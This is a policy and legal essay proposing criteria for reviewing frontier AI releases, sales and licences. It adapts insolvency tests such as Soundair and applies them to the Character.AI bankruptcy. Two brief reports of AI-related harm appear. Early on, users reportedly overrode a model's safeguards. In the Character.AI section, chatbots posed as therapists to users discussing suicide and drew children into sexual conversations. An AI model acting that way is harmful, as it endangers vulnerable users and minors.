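# Criteria for reviewing staged releases, competitive sales and licences of frontier AI models

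## What is reviewed and who reviews it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the leading GPT models from OpenAI or Claude models from Anthropic. The companies that build these models may give a few chosen users early access, license the technology to business partners, or put the finished model online for anyone to download. Sometimes the whole company is sold, by choice or because it has run out of money. Some of these steps need the consent of a court, a state attorney general, a regulator or a security agency. Existing law deals with each step separately and barely covers some of them, so it is an open question what these bodies should examine before they consent.

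### Models, weights and access

Which models count as "frontier" depends on who defines the term. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many safety practices have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that its definition is too loose for a regulator to apply, and suggests a very large amount of computing power as a first screen.

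California has since legislated a screen of that kind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general and adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. A reviewing body that relied on computing power alone would miss them. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designate "covered" models by their skill at cyber operations. A relative definition, "at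 or near the top of what exists", is harder to enforce than either of these, but it does not become outdated as models improve.

A frontier model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They begin as random values, and training on huge amounts of data adjusts them until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the resulting file costs very little, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

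Most users of frontier AI models have hosted access, which means they send requests to computers the developer controls and receive the answers, without getting a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes arrangements ranging from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces and interfaces that let customers adapt a model, to weights that anyone can download. For a reviewing body, the important distinction is whether the weights stay on the developer's servers. If they do, the developer can monitor use, refuse requests, fix a fault for every user at once and cut off a customer. Someone who has a copy of the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, use it unobserved and ignore later updates.

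An episode from June 2026 shows why it matters whether a developer keeps control of a model's weights. Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 with safeguards for public use, and reports soon followed that users could override them. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the model, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Anthropic could obey the order only because the weights had stayed on servers under its control. If the public had been able to download them, Anthropic could not have cut off access to the copies.

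Hosted access is not fully reversible either. A user who has found a software flaw with a model's help still knows about it after the developer closes the account. Attackers can also steal closed weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Every copy made for a buyer or licensee therefore also needs protection from theft.

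### What passes in each transaction

The main transactions differ in what the recipient gets and in how far anyone can take it back.

| Transaction | What passes, and to whom | Can anyone undo it? | Who receives payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Hosted access, to a few users first and then to more | Largely. The developer can end access but cannot recall what users have learned or made | The developer, if it charges users |
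| Sale of a company or its weights | Ownership of the business or the model, to one buyer | With difficulty once the sale closes, and the seller may have kept copies | The seller; in insolvency, its creditors first |
| Exclusive model licence | The right to use or copy the model, to one licensee; the owner promises not to license others | The right can end as the contract provides, but a delivered copy may survive it | Usually the owner, through a fee or a share of revenue |
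| Non-exclusive model licence | The same right, to one licensee among possibly many | As for an exclusive licence, with more copies to trace if there are more licensees | Usually the owner |
| Open release of weights | A copy of the weights, to anyone who downloads them | No | Usually nobody |

Staged release became prominent in 2026. In April Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout. Staged release is attractive because a developer can stop at the first stage, as both companies could have done.

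Licences are harder to interpret. Microsoft has long held a licence to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April that this licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Under the new terms, Microsoft, the licensee, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying one to Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. A reviewer who looked only for a licence fee would misunderstand the deal, because it also covers cloud computing and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

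The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a consumer chatbot company, brought a sale and a licence before the same court. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company proposed to sell its app and business to a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million in cash, and to license its technology to Disney for $20 million. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* describes the licence that Disney sought as non-exclusive and perpetual. Because the licence is non-exclusive, another buyer can still take over a working business. The licence also does not lapse with time, so the court's one good opportunity to attach conditions is before it approves the deal.

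Open release differs from other kinds of release because it cannot be undone. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that someone saved or reposted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the models. Downloadable models often come with licence terms. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that these may restrict certain uses or cap monthly users, and that a company may lose its permission to use the model if it is sold. Such terms give the owner grounds to sue but do not stop the model from running.

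### Two meanings of "licence"

So far, "licence" has meant a private contract by which an owner lets another party use or copy a model. Writers on AI policy often use the word to mean a government's permission to build or release a model. Anderljung and colleagues use this second meaning when they discuss "licensure regimes", as does Smith (2024) in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. "Release approval" is a clearer name for permission to release a model.

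Smith's illustration shows how easily the two senses of "licence" can be confused. He imagines Microsoft needing government permission to run data centres for training, and OpenAI needing one permission to train a model there and another to deploy it. The two companies also have a private licence between them covering the same models. A company can easily hold a private licence without government permission, or the reverse. The private licence settles who may profit from the technology and binds only the parties. Government permission would be meant to protect outsiders, and the state could refuse it even if both parties were content.

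American federal law imposes no general duty to obtain approval before releasing a model. The June order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading its provisions on model deployment as authority for mandatory licensing. In practice, the resulting arrangement may be closer to licensing than the text suggests, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would make prior approval compulsory.

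### The reviewing bodies and their remits

A bankruptcy court has the clearest power to refuse approval. It is concerned with the estate, which is nearly everything the insolvent company owns, and with the creditors who hope to be paid from it. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell assets free of old claims if it meets certain conditions, and section 365 lets it transfer many of its contracts to a buyer. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that it may be unclear what an AI company has to sell, because its own code and data are often mixed with models, datasets and services that belong to others.

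Courts have held that an insolvent company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive licence without the licensor's consent. In some federal circuits, including the Third, which covers Delaware, the company may not even be able to keep the licence. If an insolvent company built its product on another developer's model, that developer may therefore have something close to a veto over the sale. The firm found virtually no cases to guide courts on these questions. Section 363 hearings do not ordinarily consider public safety, and if the issue is raised, it is likely to be through someone's objection.

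The objector will often be a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who enforces consumer protection and other state laws. Attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data, including children's chat records, and the company says the buyer will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18. In a bankruptcy, attorneys general argue before a judge, who makes the decision. Outside bankruptcy, they have powers of their own. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and attorneys general commonly supervise charitable assets, which matters when a non-profit controls a developer.

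Market regulators (in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department) protect competition, but their reach has depended considerably on how a deal is structured. In 2024 Microsoft paid around $650 million to license the technology of the start-up Inflection and hired nearly all its staff. Amazon did much the same with Adept for about $330 million. Google negotiated a $2 billion licence fee with Character.AI, partly to buy out early investors, and hired its founders. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) relays an account that Google and Character.AI had considered an acquisition but concluded that regulators would probably not allow it. Licensing a technology and hiring the people who understand it can transfer most of what a sale would, so a reviewing body should examine what a deal transfers, whatever the parties call it.

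Besides the NSA, the main security agency for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. By May 2026, all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and it had completed more than 40 assessments. But the agreements are voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing. Export control, which Anthropic has faced, is by contrast compulsory.

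Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that the federal review exempts open-source models, based on what unnamed sources told the news outlet Axios. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check this. If the report is right, the main federal review does not cover open-source releases, the only kind that nobody can undo.

### Why the criteria come partly from insolvency law

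No single enacted test covers all these steps. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, federal safeguards are mostly voluntary and the bills in Congress are not law. California's statute took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which do not amount to a test for approving a particular sale or release. If a company sold its model weights, a judge could review the price, an attorney general the handling of user data, and an agency the national security risks, but none of them would be responsible for combining their findings.

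Insolvency law may offer more complete criteria. Its courts regularly have to approve deals that others negotiated, over assets the courts cannot value themselves, on behalf of people who took no part in the negotiations. Canadian judges have reduced this task to four questions, known as the Soundair test after a 1991 Ontario appeal. The test, or its American counterpart, applies more or less directly to the sale of an insolvent AI company, but it is only an imperfect analogy for a staged release or an ordinary licence. When a court approves a poor sale, identifiable creditors lose money, whereas approving the wrong release may injure strangers who have no claim in the proceedings, and the reviewing body may be unable to reverse its decision.

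With that limit in mind, a reviewing body has these questions to answer:

- Did the seller make a proper effort to get the best price, and when should the highest bid lose?
- Is the recipient fit to hold the model and able to guard it?
- What evidence of safety should a developer produce before a staged release widens?
- Was the process honest, and can anyone outside it tell?
- Whose interests does the decision change, including people with no contract or claim, and did they get fair treatment?
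- How far should the body trust the developer's own judgement on any of these points?

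## The court test for approving a competitive sale

The four questions that Canadian judges ask about an insolvency sale come from a dispute over a small airline. By early 1990 Soundair Corporation, an air transport company, was in financial difficulty and owed at least $65 million to the Royal Bank of Canada and about $9.5 million to two related lenders, together called CCFL. One of its divisions, Air Toronto, flew between Toronto and mid-sized American cities and fed passengers to Air Canada's routes. At the bank's request, an Ontario court appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young as receiver, the officer who takes charge of an insolvent company's property and sells it for the creditors. The court told the receiver to keep Air Toronto flying and sell it as a working business, to Air Canada if possible and otherwise to another buyer.

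### Two offers for Air Toronto

McMillan's *Book of Authorities of the Receiver* (2018), a law firm's court filing, reproduces the 1991 appeal judgment. Air Canada had the first, exclusive right to negotiate for Air Toronto. It had earlier indicated a price of $18 million, but after inspecting the business it offered $8.1 million, on condition that there were $4 million of tangible assets. The receiver thought Air Toronto was worth $10 million to $12 million and let the offer lapse. Air Canada then announced that it would not bid in an auction. Air Toronto's feeder traffic was valuable only to Canada's two national airlines, so the receiver turned to the other one, Canadian Airlines International. In February 1991 the receiver signed a letter of intent with a Canadian Airlines subsidiary, Ontario Express, and promised not to negotiate with anyone else in the meantime.

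Ontario Express and a sister company made their offer on 6 March. The next day Air Canada returned with a joint offer with CCFL, one of the two creditors.

| | Ontario Express | Air Canada and CCFL |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $2 million | $6 million |
| Later payments | A royalty on gross revenue for five years | A royalty on profits for five years, up to $3 million |
| Condition | The buyer finds financing within 45 days, on terms it accepts | The two creditors' dispute over the proceeds ends largely in CCFL's favour |

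The receiver accepted the Ontario Express offer on 8 March. It had no power over the dispute between the creditors, and if it waited for Air Canada to drop its condition about that dispute, it might lose the only acceptable offer it had received in ten months. It also concluded that the Ontario Express offer, with a smaller cash payment and a royalty on revenue, was worth more overall. Air Canada and CCFL then removed their condition and bid again. The Royal Bank now supported them because CCFL had agreed that the bank would get $5 million of the $6 million. So both creditors, who together expected to lose more than $50 million, asked the court to reject the receiver's sale. The first judge approved it, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision two to one.

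Justice Galligan, who wrote the main judgment, took the test from a 1986 decision, *Crown Trust v. Rosenberg*. A court should consider:

- whether the receiver made a sufficient effort to get the best price and did not act improvidently (carelessly with the value of the property);
- the interests of all parties;
- the efficacy and integrity of the process by which the receiver obtained offers;
- whether there was unfairness in the working out of that process.

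Galligan found that the receiver met all four parts of the test. He held that creditors' interests come first, but that a buyer who has negotiated at length and at some expense also has interests that deserve protection. The main complaint about fairness was that the receiver never gave bidders the sales document it had been drafting. Galligan thought the draft contained little that a serious buyer would need, and pointed out that Air Canada already knew the airline thoroughly and had insisted on exclusive talks during its own negotiations. He gave no weight to the bank's support for the rival offer because the bank had been promised a larger share in return. He added that creditors who ask for a court-appointed receiver avoid the risks of running a sale themselves but give up control of it in exchange.

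Justice Goodman, dissenting, accepted that the receiver had acted in good faith but thought it had treated CCFL unfairly. The receiver had known since December 1990 that CCFL wanted to bid. It told CCFL to wait for the sales document, prepared at least six drafts, released none, and then promised Ontario Express exclusive talks, extending the promise three times. When CCFL made a conditional offer, nobody asked whether it would drop the condition, although it did so at the first meeting a few days later. The offer that the receiver preferred was also conditional, and Goodman considered it little more than a 45-day option. He quoted an earlier judge's remark about investors who agree on what to do, "It is their money," and saw no reason to overrule the only two parties with a financial stake.

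Justice McKinlay cast the deciding vote on narrower grounds than Galligan's. She agreed with the result because the asset was so unusual, and warned that the same procedure was unlikely to suit many other sales. She wrote that the court should examine the procedure with great care if the only parties with a real interest oppose a sale. Only one of the three judges showed the degree of deference to receivers for which *Soundair* is usually cited.

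### Why a higher late offer usually fails

Under *Soundair*, a higher offer that arrives after the receiver has signed matters only as evidence of how well the receiver did its job. The court disregards an offer that is only slightly higher, but it may consider competing bids itself if the offer is so much higher that the receiver appears careless for accepting the lower price. The court also judges the receiver on what the receiver knew when it signed, so Galligan assessed the choice as it stood on 8 March, when the rival offer still carried its unacceptable condition.

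Part of the reason is expertise. Judges do not know how to sell airlines, so they appoint a receiver that does. The other part is the effect on future sales. If a signed agreement only started further bidding at the hearing, buyers would hold back their best price until then, or not spend money on negotiating at all. A court that refuses a better late offer may lose money for the creditors in that case in the hope of better prices for creditors in later ones. Goodman replied that private sales vary too much for one refusal to approve a signed agreement to cause the "chaos" the majority feared. Neither side had data on how buyers behave.

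Justice Kimmel (2024) approved a receiver's sale of industrial land in Ontario in *Kingsett Mortgage Corporation v. Churchill Lands United Inc*, although the owner had produced an offer 80% higher. The accepted price was about 10% of the appraised value and the late offer about 17%, so if a low price proved carelessness, both offers would fail. The late bidder had not seen the confidential files from which the other bidders learned of problems with the land. Reopening the sale would also have added interest and fees, offsetting at least part of a price difference that was small in dollar terms. The case does not show that a court would ignore an 80% difference in the price of a large company.

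Courts treat appraisals with similar caution. The law firm MLT Aikins describes a 2019 Alberta appeal over the sale of two hotels. The receiver had contacted more than 1,290 possible buyers and accepted a price substantially below the appraised value. The appeal court approved the sale, holding that a receiver must act in a commercially reasonable way and that a court should not substitute its own ideas about how to market the property.

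### Approving the process and approving the sale

In *Soundair* the court reviewed the sale only after the receiver had chosen a buyer. Courts now often approve the rules of a sale before bidding starts and then approve the result. The McMillan filing includes a 2012 example, the sale of blutip, a small hydrogen-technology company. At the first stage, the judge asked whether the proposed process was fair and transparent, suited the circumstances, and would give the best chance of a good price.

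Blutip's main lender served as opening bidder, the buyer whose agreed offer sets the floor for an auction. It offered about $3.7 million, mostly by cancelling debt the company owed it, and any rival had to beat this by at least $100,000. An opening bidder spends money investigating the business and may still lose, so the seller often promises it a break-up fee or repayment of its expenses. Such a promise also deters rivals, because part of what a winning rival pays will go to the opening bidder. The lender could recover at most $75,000, about 2% of its bid, which the receiver compared with a range of 1.8% to 5% in earlier cases. The judge said that he was accepting the lender's offer only as an entry in the auction and that the sale itself would need a separate hearing.

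Nortel, the Canadian telecoms company that failed in 2009, used the same method on a much larger scale. It proposed to auction its main wireless business with Nokia Siemens Networks as opening bidder at $650 million. Stikeman Elliott's *Book of Authorities of the Applicants* (2025) reproduces the reasons of Justice Morawetz, who approved the bidding rules, including a break-up fee, immediately after an American judge in Delaware had done so. Nortel had not put any restructuring plan to a vote of its creditors, so Morawetz first had to decide whether it should be selling at all. He accepted four questions:

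- Is a sale warranted at this time?
- Will it benefit the whole "economic community"?
- Does any creditor have a genuine reason to object?
- Is there a better viable alternative?

The court could leave the *Soundair* questions until there was a winner. Ericsson won with $1.13 billion against a final bid of $1.0325 billion from Nokia Siemens, according to Lexpert's *Nortel Sells CDMA Business and LTE Access Assets to Ericsson for US$1.13B*. The winning price was 74% above the opening bid, although nobody can know what an auction without an opening bidder would have raised. Bidding rules can exclude serious buyers. Associated Press' *Courts OK $1.13B sale of Nortel assets to Ericsson* (2009) reports that Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, informally offered $1.1 billion but could not take part because it refused certain terms. A witness who defended the sale told a parliamentary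 committee that the court had insisted on bids it could compare like for like, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A reviewing body therefore needs to examine the conditions of entry before the auction, because it may never see the excluded offers afterwards.

Parliament put criteria for such sales into section 36 of the Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act, which came into force a few months after the Nortel ruling. In these cases the company's managers usually stay in charge, and a court-appointed monitor watches them. Under Department of Justice Canada's *Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act* (1985), the court must consider, among other things:

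- whether the process was reasonable in the circumstances;
- whether the monitor approved the process;
- whether the monitor reported that the sale would benefit creditors more than a sale in bankruptcy;
- how far the company consulted its creditors;
- the effects on creditors and other interested parties;
- whether the price is reasonable and fair, given the market value.

Most of these factors concern how the sale was run and what it will bring in. Morawetz's first and last questions, about whether to sell now and whether something else would be better, have no direct equivalent on the list, though "among other things" allows a court to consider them. Dentons' *Asset Sales In The CCAA* (2009) noted that he gave importance to keeping the business running, which section 36 does not list either.

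Section 36 is stricter when the buyer is a director, officer or controlling owner of the company, or someone related to them. The court may then approve the sale only if the company made good-faith efforts to sell to outsiders and the insider's offer is better than any other made in the process. Law Times' *CCAA amendment changes game for dispositions* traces the section partly to concern about owners who bankrupt one company after another and buy back the assets cheaply. If the buyer is unrelated, the court may accept a bid that is not the highest. According to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, courts will usually approve a lower offer if the company and the monitor both support it and can show that the process was fair.

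### The American version

American courts ask similar questions under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. According to the law firm Venable (2002), a company that wants to sell most of its assets before creditors vote on a plan must show a sound business purpose, accurate and reasonable notice, a fair price and good faith. The company does not need an independent monitor's approval, so the judge and the objectors have to do more of the checking.

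The business-purpose requirement comes from the bankruptcy of Lionel, a toy retailer. In 1983 the company asked to sell its 82% stake in Dale, a profitable business and its most valuable asset, for $43 million in cash, according to OpenJurist's *Lionel Corporation Committee of Equity Security Holders v. Lionel Corporation*. The appeals court ruled that the judge must "expressly find" a good business reason from the evidence at the hearing, as quoted in a later judgment in vLex's *Chateaugay Corp., In re*. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York has interpreted the rule to mean that a company cannot routinely sell everything at the start of a case over objections.

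The leading case on good faith is *In Re Abbotts Dairies of Pennsylvania, Inc* (Judge Seitz, 1986). Abbotts, a dairy company, filed for bankruptcy in August 1984 and obtained a hearing the same afternoon. Its chief executive testified that the company would have to stop operating the next day unless the court let a buyer, ADC, effectively take over the business. On cross-examination he admitted that ADC had agreed to employ him as a consultant at his existing salary of $150,000, and had offered him a five-year executive post if the full sale went through. The notice to other bidders mentioned neither job. Two rivals bid but withdrew after the court refused one of them the conditions it wanted. The court then confirmed the sale to ADC without hearing the roughly ten witnesses an objecting creditor had brought.

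The appeals court held that a bankruptcy judge must make a finding on the buyer's good faith, and that approving the sale does not imply one. It did not decide whether there had been collusion. Fraud, collusion with the seller or other bidders, or an attempt to take grossly unfair advantage of rivals would defeat good faith. The court also rejected the argument that the auction had proved the price was fair, because there had been no real auction if the buyer and seller had arranged the emergency to discourage competition. Section 363(n) of the Code separately allows a trustee to cancel a sale if bidders agreed among themselves to control the price.

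The finding matters because once a sale to a good-faith buyer has closed, a successful appeal does not undo it unless someone obtained a court order suspending the sale during the appeal. American law makes these sales final so that buyers can rely on them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The court tests rest on assumptions that may not hold for a frontier model, even in a bankruptcy such as Character.AI's in 2026, where section 363 applies directly.

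One assumption behind the court test is that there is a single scarce asset. Air Toronto could have only one owner, so accepting a late bid meant taking the airline away from a buyer who had bargained for it in good faith. A developer can license the same model non-exclusively to many customers, so a late applicant takes nothing from an earlier one. The main argument against late offers is therefore much weaker for these licences, although it still applies to a sale or an exclusive licence. However, someone has to guard each extra copy of the weights, and the sale of an airline involves no comparable cost.

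Copying also makes it harder to let bidders inspect a model. In Kimmel's case the late offer counted for little partly because the bidder had not looked at the confidential files. But a bidder that receives a model's weights to inspect them has most of what is for sale, even if it loses. Bidders can test the model on the seller's servers instead, and a reviewing body could require this when it approves the bidding rules.

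A more serious difficulty is that the insolvency tests treat the asset as harmless in any buyer's hands. The *Soundair* judges did not ask which buyer would fly more safely, and could reasonably leave that to aviation regulators. Similarly, TradeArabia's *Courts approve Nortel wireless sale to Ericsson* (2009) reported that, after both courts had approved the sale, it was still unclear whether the Canadian government would intervene. If a court leaves a frontier model's safety to others, it may go unexamined, because the American testing agreements are voluntary and no general approval requirement exists.

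The tests also assume that the creditors bear the loss if the decision is wrong. In his dissent in *Soundair*, Goodman put the difference between the offers at $3 million to $4 million in cash at closing, and the creditors knew what they stood to lose. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the losses have no obvious limit and the creditors have no right to accept them on others' behalf, so Goodman's argument that investors may do as they like with their own money does not apply.

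Canadian law gives courts some room to consider outsiders. Section 36 mentions "other interested parties", and the Supreme Court of Canada, in a 2020 decision that Stikeman Elliott also reproduces, listed protecting the public interest among the aims of the Act. However, the outsiders whom judges have considered had some tie to the business, such as the roughly 8,600 customers and 200 employees in one sale that Morawetz cited. An objector could ask a court to consider the potential victims of a misused model as well, but none of these cases shows that it would.

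The court's deference in *Soundair* also depended on who was selling. A receiver is an officer of the court and has no stake in which buyer wins. A developer that wants to release or license its own model stands to profit from the decision, so it is closer to the insiders who face extra scrutiny under section 36. *Soundair* alone therefore does not justify giving a developer the deference that a court gives a receiver.

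Finally, the rule that a court should ignore evidence that emerged after the receiver signed makes sense for prices but would be dangerous for safety. Suppose a tester finds, between the signing and the hearing, that a model can be made to give detailed help with a biological weapon. This finding is irrelevant to whether the seller negotiated well, but highly relevant to what will happen if the transfer goes ahead. Buyers need some certainty, and the bidding rules can provide it by stating in advance which kinds of new safety evidence would stop the deal.

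### What carries over

Separating the two approvals would also work well for AI models, particularly for staged releases. A reviewing body could first approve the rules for widening access, including the evidence required at each stage, and later decide whether the developer has met them. As in the blutip case, approving the rules would not commit the body to approving the result. The developer would know the requirements before spending money on meeting them, and both sides would find it harder to change them after seeing the results.

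Morawetz's questions may be more useful here than the *Soundair* questions, because they allow the reviewing body to conclude that nothing should be sold yet. "Is there a better viable alternative?" is a practical question for a model because a customer who wants a copy of the weights may need only hosted access, which the developer can withdraw. When considering "Is a sale warranted at this time?", the reviewing body should ask where the urgency comes from. An insolvent AI company may really be about to lose its staff and computing contracts, but *Abbotts Dairies* is a reminder that a seller and its favoured buyer can also create a deadline themselves.

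The body should also keep the requirement of express findings, making a specific finding on each point and naming the evidence for it. A high price does not establish that the buyer can protect the weights, just as the auction of the dairy did not establish good faith. The body should also ask every supporter of the deal what they will receive if it goes through, since in both *Soundair* and *Abbotts Dairies* an important supporter had been promised a benefit.

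Under section 36, if the insolvent company had already licensed its intellectual property, a sale does not affect the licensee's right to keep using it for the rest of the agreement, as long as the licensee follows its terms. This protects a business that has built its products on the model, but a careful buyer who wants to withdraw a dangerous model may have to honour licences it would never have granted. A court should therefore see those licences before it approves the sale.

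The *Soundair* questions would also need an order of priority, which Galligan deliberately did not give them. When the worst outcome is a disappointing price, a judge can weigh effort, interests, integrity and fairness together. When the model being sold could cause serious harm, weighing them together might allow a very high bid to make up for a buyer's poor security. It would be safer to decide first which bidders are fit to hold the model, and then compare prices only among them.

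## The Character.AI sale as an application of the test

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon has to rule on the sale of its business and the licence to Disney. He will apply section 363, but the four *Soundair* questions are a convenient way to sort the facts.

Character.AI was no longer a frontier developer by then. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, the company stopped developing its own models after its founders left for Google, and relied on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others. Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), a Polish report on the bankruptcy, describes the switch as a way to cut losses. Anyone can download the original models, so the adapted versions would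 give a malicious buyer little new capability. The case is therefore useful mainly for showing how to apply the test. The people most at risk are the chatbots' users, many of them children, rather than the strangers whom a misused frontier model could harm.

### From bankruptcy to auction

Character.AI was popular but lost money. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* puts its revenue in August 2026 at $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per active user, while computing alone cost 58 cents per user. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had looked for funding, but only one of 28 possible partners made an offer, which proved unworkable.

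In September Disney hired most of the staff. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the 86 employees moved, including the chief executive. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, managers had begun to doubt whether the company could survive the loss of employees, and Disney let the people it hired keep the service running during the sale. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* puts the hired employees' pay at $60 million a year, plus $30 million to retain them, and gives expected total spending as $180 million over three years. Three years' pay alone comes to $180 million, so it is unclear whether the total includes the retention money.

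The main steps since then are these:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 October | The company proposes Disney as opening bidder for the licence |
| 4 November | The court approves the bidding rules |
| 14 November | The company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the rest of the business |
| 18 November | The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, appoints a privacy ombudsman |
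| 20 November | The states object to the sale to Smirks and Pangs |
| 24 November | The judge says he will approve Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder |
| 1 December | Auction |
| 2 December | The company announces that Smirks and Pangs and Disney have won |
| 7 December | Scheduled hearing on final approval |

The latest ruling, on 24 November, covers only the opening bid, so neither deal is final. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked the judge to postpone the final hearing by seven days.

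### What the bids add up to

Published figures for the price differ because some include non-cash items and some include Disney's licence. Smirks and Pangs first bid $10 million in cash and promised to take over some of the company's obligations. It won with $24.7 million in cash, and CNA reports that non-cash items bring the value of that bid to $32 million. Geoghegan's total of $44.7 million for the two sales adds Disney's $20 million for the licence to the $24.7 million in cash. With the non-cash items, the two sales are worth about $52 million.

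The break-up fee of $350,000 was 3.5% of the opening cash bid, within the range the receiver cited in blutip. Since Smirks and Pangs won, the fee should not fall due.

Legal Reader reports that Disney's licence costs up to $20 million, applies worldwide, and covers parts of the company's AI technology and its safety systems. Disney also committed to hiring at least 60 employees. The licence does not include the platform or users' chats.

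### The states' objections and the company's replies

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of the business. Their case, described in the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026), begins with the company's chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belong to users registered as minors. Some users discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists, and some children were drawn into sexual conversations. The company links each chat to a profile, location data and, for users it flagged, a risk score.

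The states made these main complaints about the proposed terms:

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data again.
- Smirks and Pangs came into existence on 13 November, one day before the company selected it. The contract named no parent company or investors, and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn.
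- The company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal liabilities, but had not given the same information to the court, the states or users.
- The chatbot service itself appears to break state consumer law, and new chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January 2027.

They asked the judge to reject the terms, the bidder and the break-up fee. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions that protect users. Their filing, which Athrappully quotes, relies partly on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to state law. It also cites the federal rule against disclosing the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent.

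The ombudsman advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy and can recommend ways to limit any loss of it, but she cannot block the sale. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the US Trustee asked for an ombudsman because the company had made conflicting statements to users. Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose their data in a sale of the business, but a notice on its website promised that it did not sell personal information for money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the ombudsman's remit covers AI-related assets and the operation of the platform as well as the chats.

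The company's position changed as the case went on. In October its lawyer told the court that nobody had yet offered to buy the user data or the chatbot business, and that Disney did not want the kind of data that worried the states. In November the company asked to keep the backer of Smirks and Pangs confidential, because disclosure might reveal investment plans and weaken the buyer against competitors. After the auction, it made its largest concession by excluding under-18 users' accounts and data. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes a statement in which the company denied selling data to a "data buyer" and said that adult users' information was moving with the platform so that they could keep using their accounts.

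This concession meets part of the states' minimum request. It does not cover adults' sensitive chats, and a promise about which accounts will move does not limit what the new owner may do with them.

### Price and effort

The first *Soundair* question concerns the effort to get the best price, and the evidence of that effort is fairly good for the sale of the business. The auction raised the cash price by almost 150%, although the final deal leaves out the under-18 accounts. An opening bidder has little reason to more than double its own offer unless it faces a rival or a seller who might refuse, so there was probably some competition, though neither CNA nor Engadget names another bidder. The combined cash from both deals is still below $50 million, which CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* gives as the bottom of the company's range for the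 value of its assets. That range was a rough estimate made at filing, and a court would probably give it less weight than the auction result.

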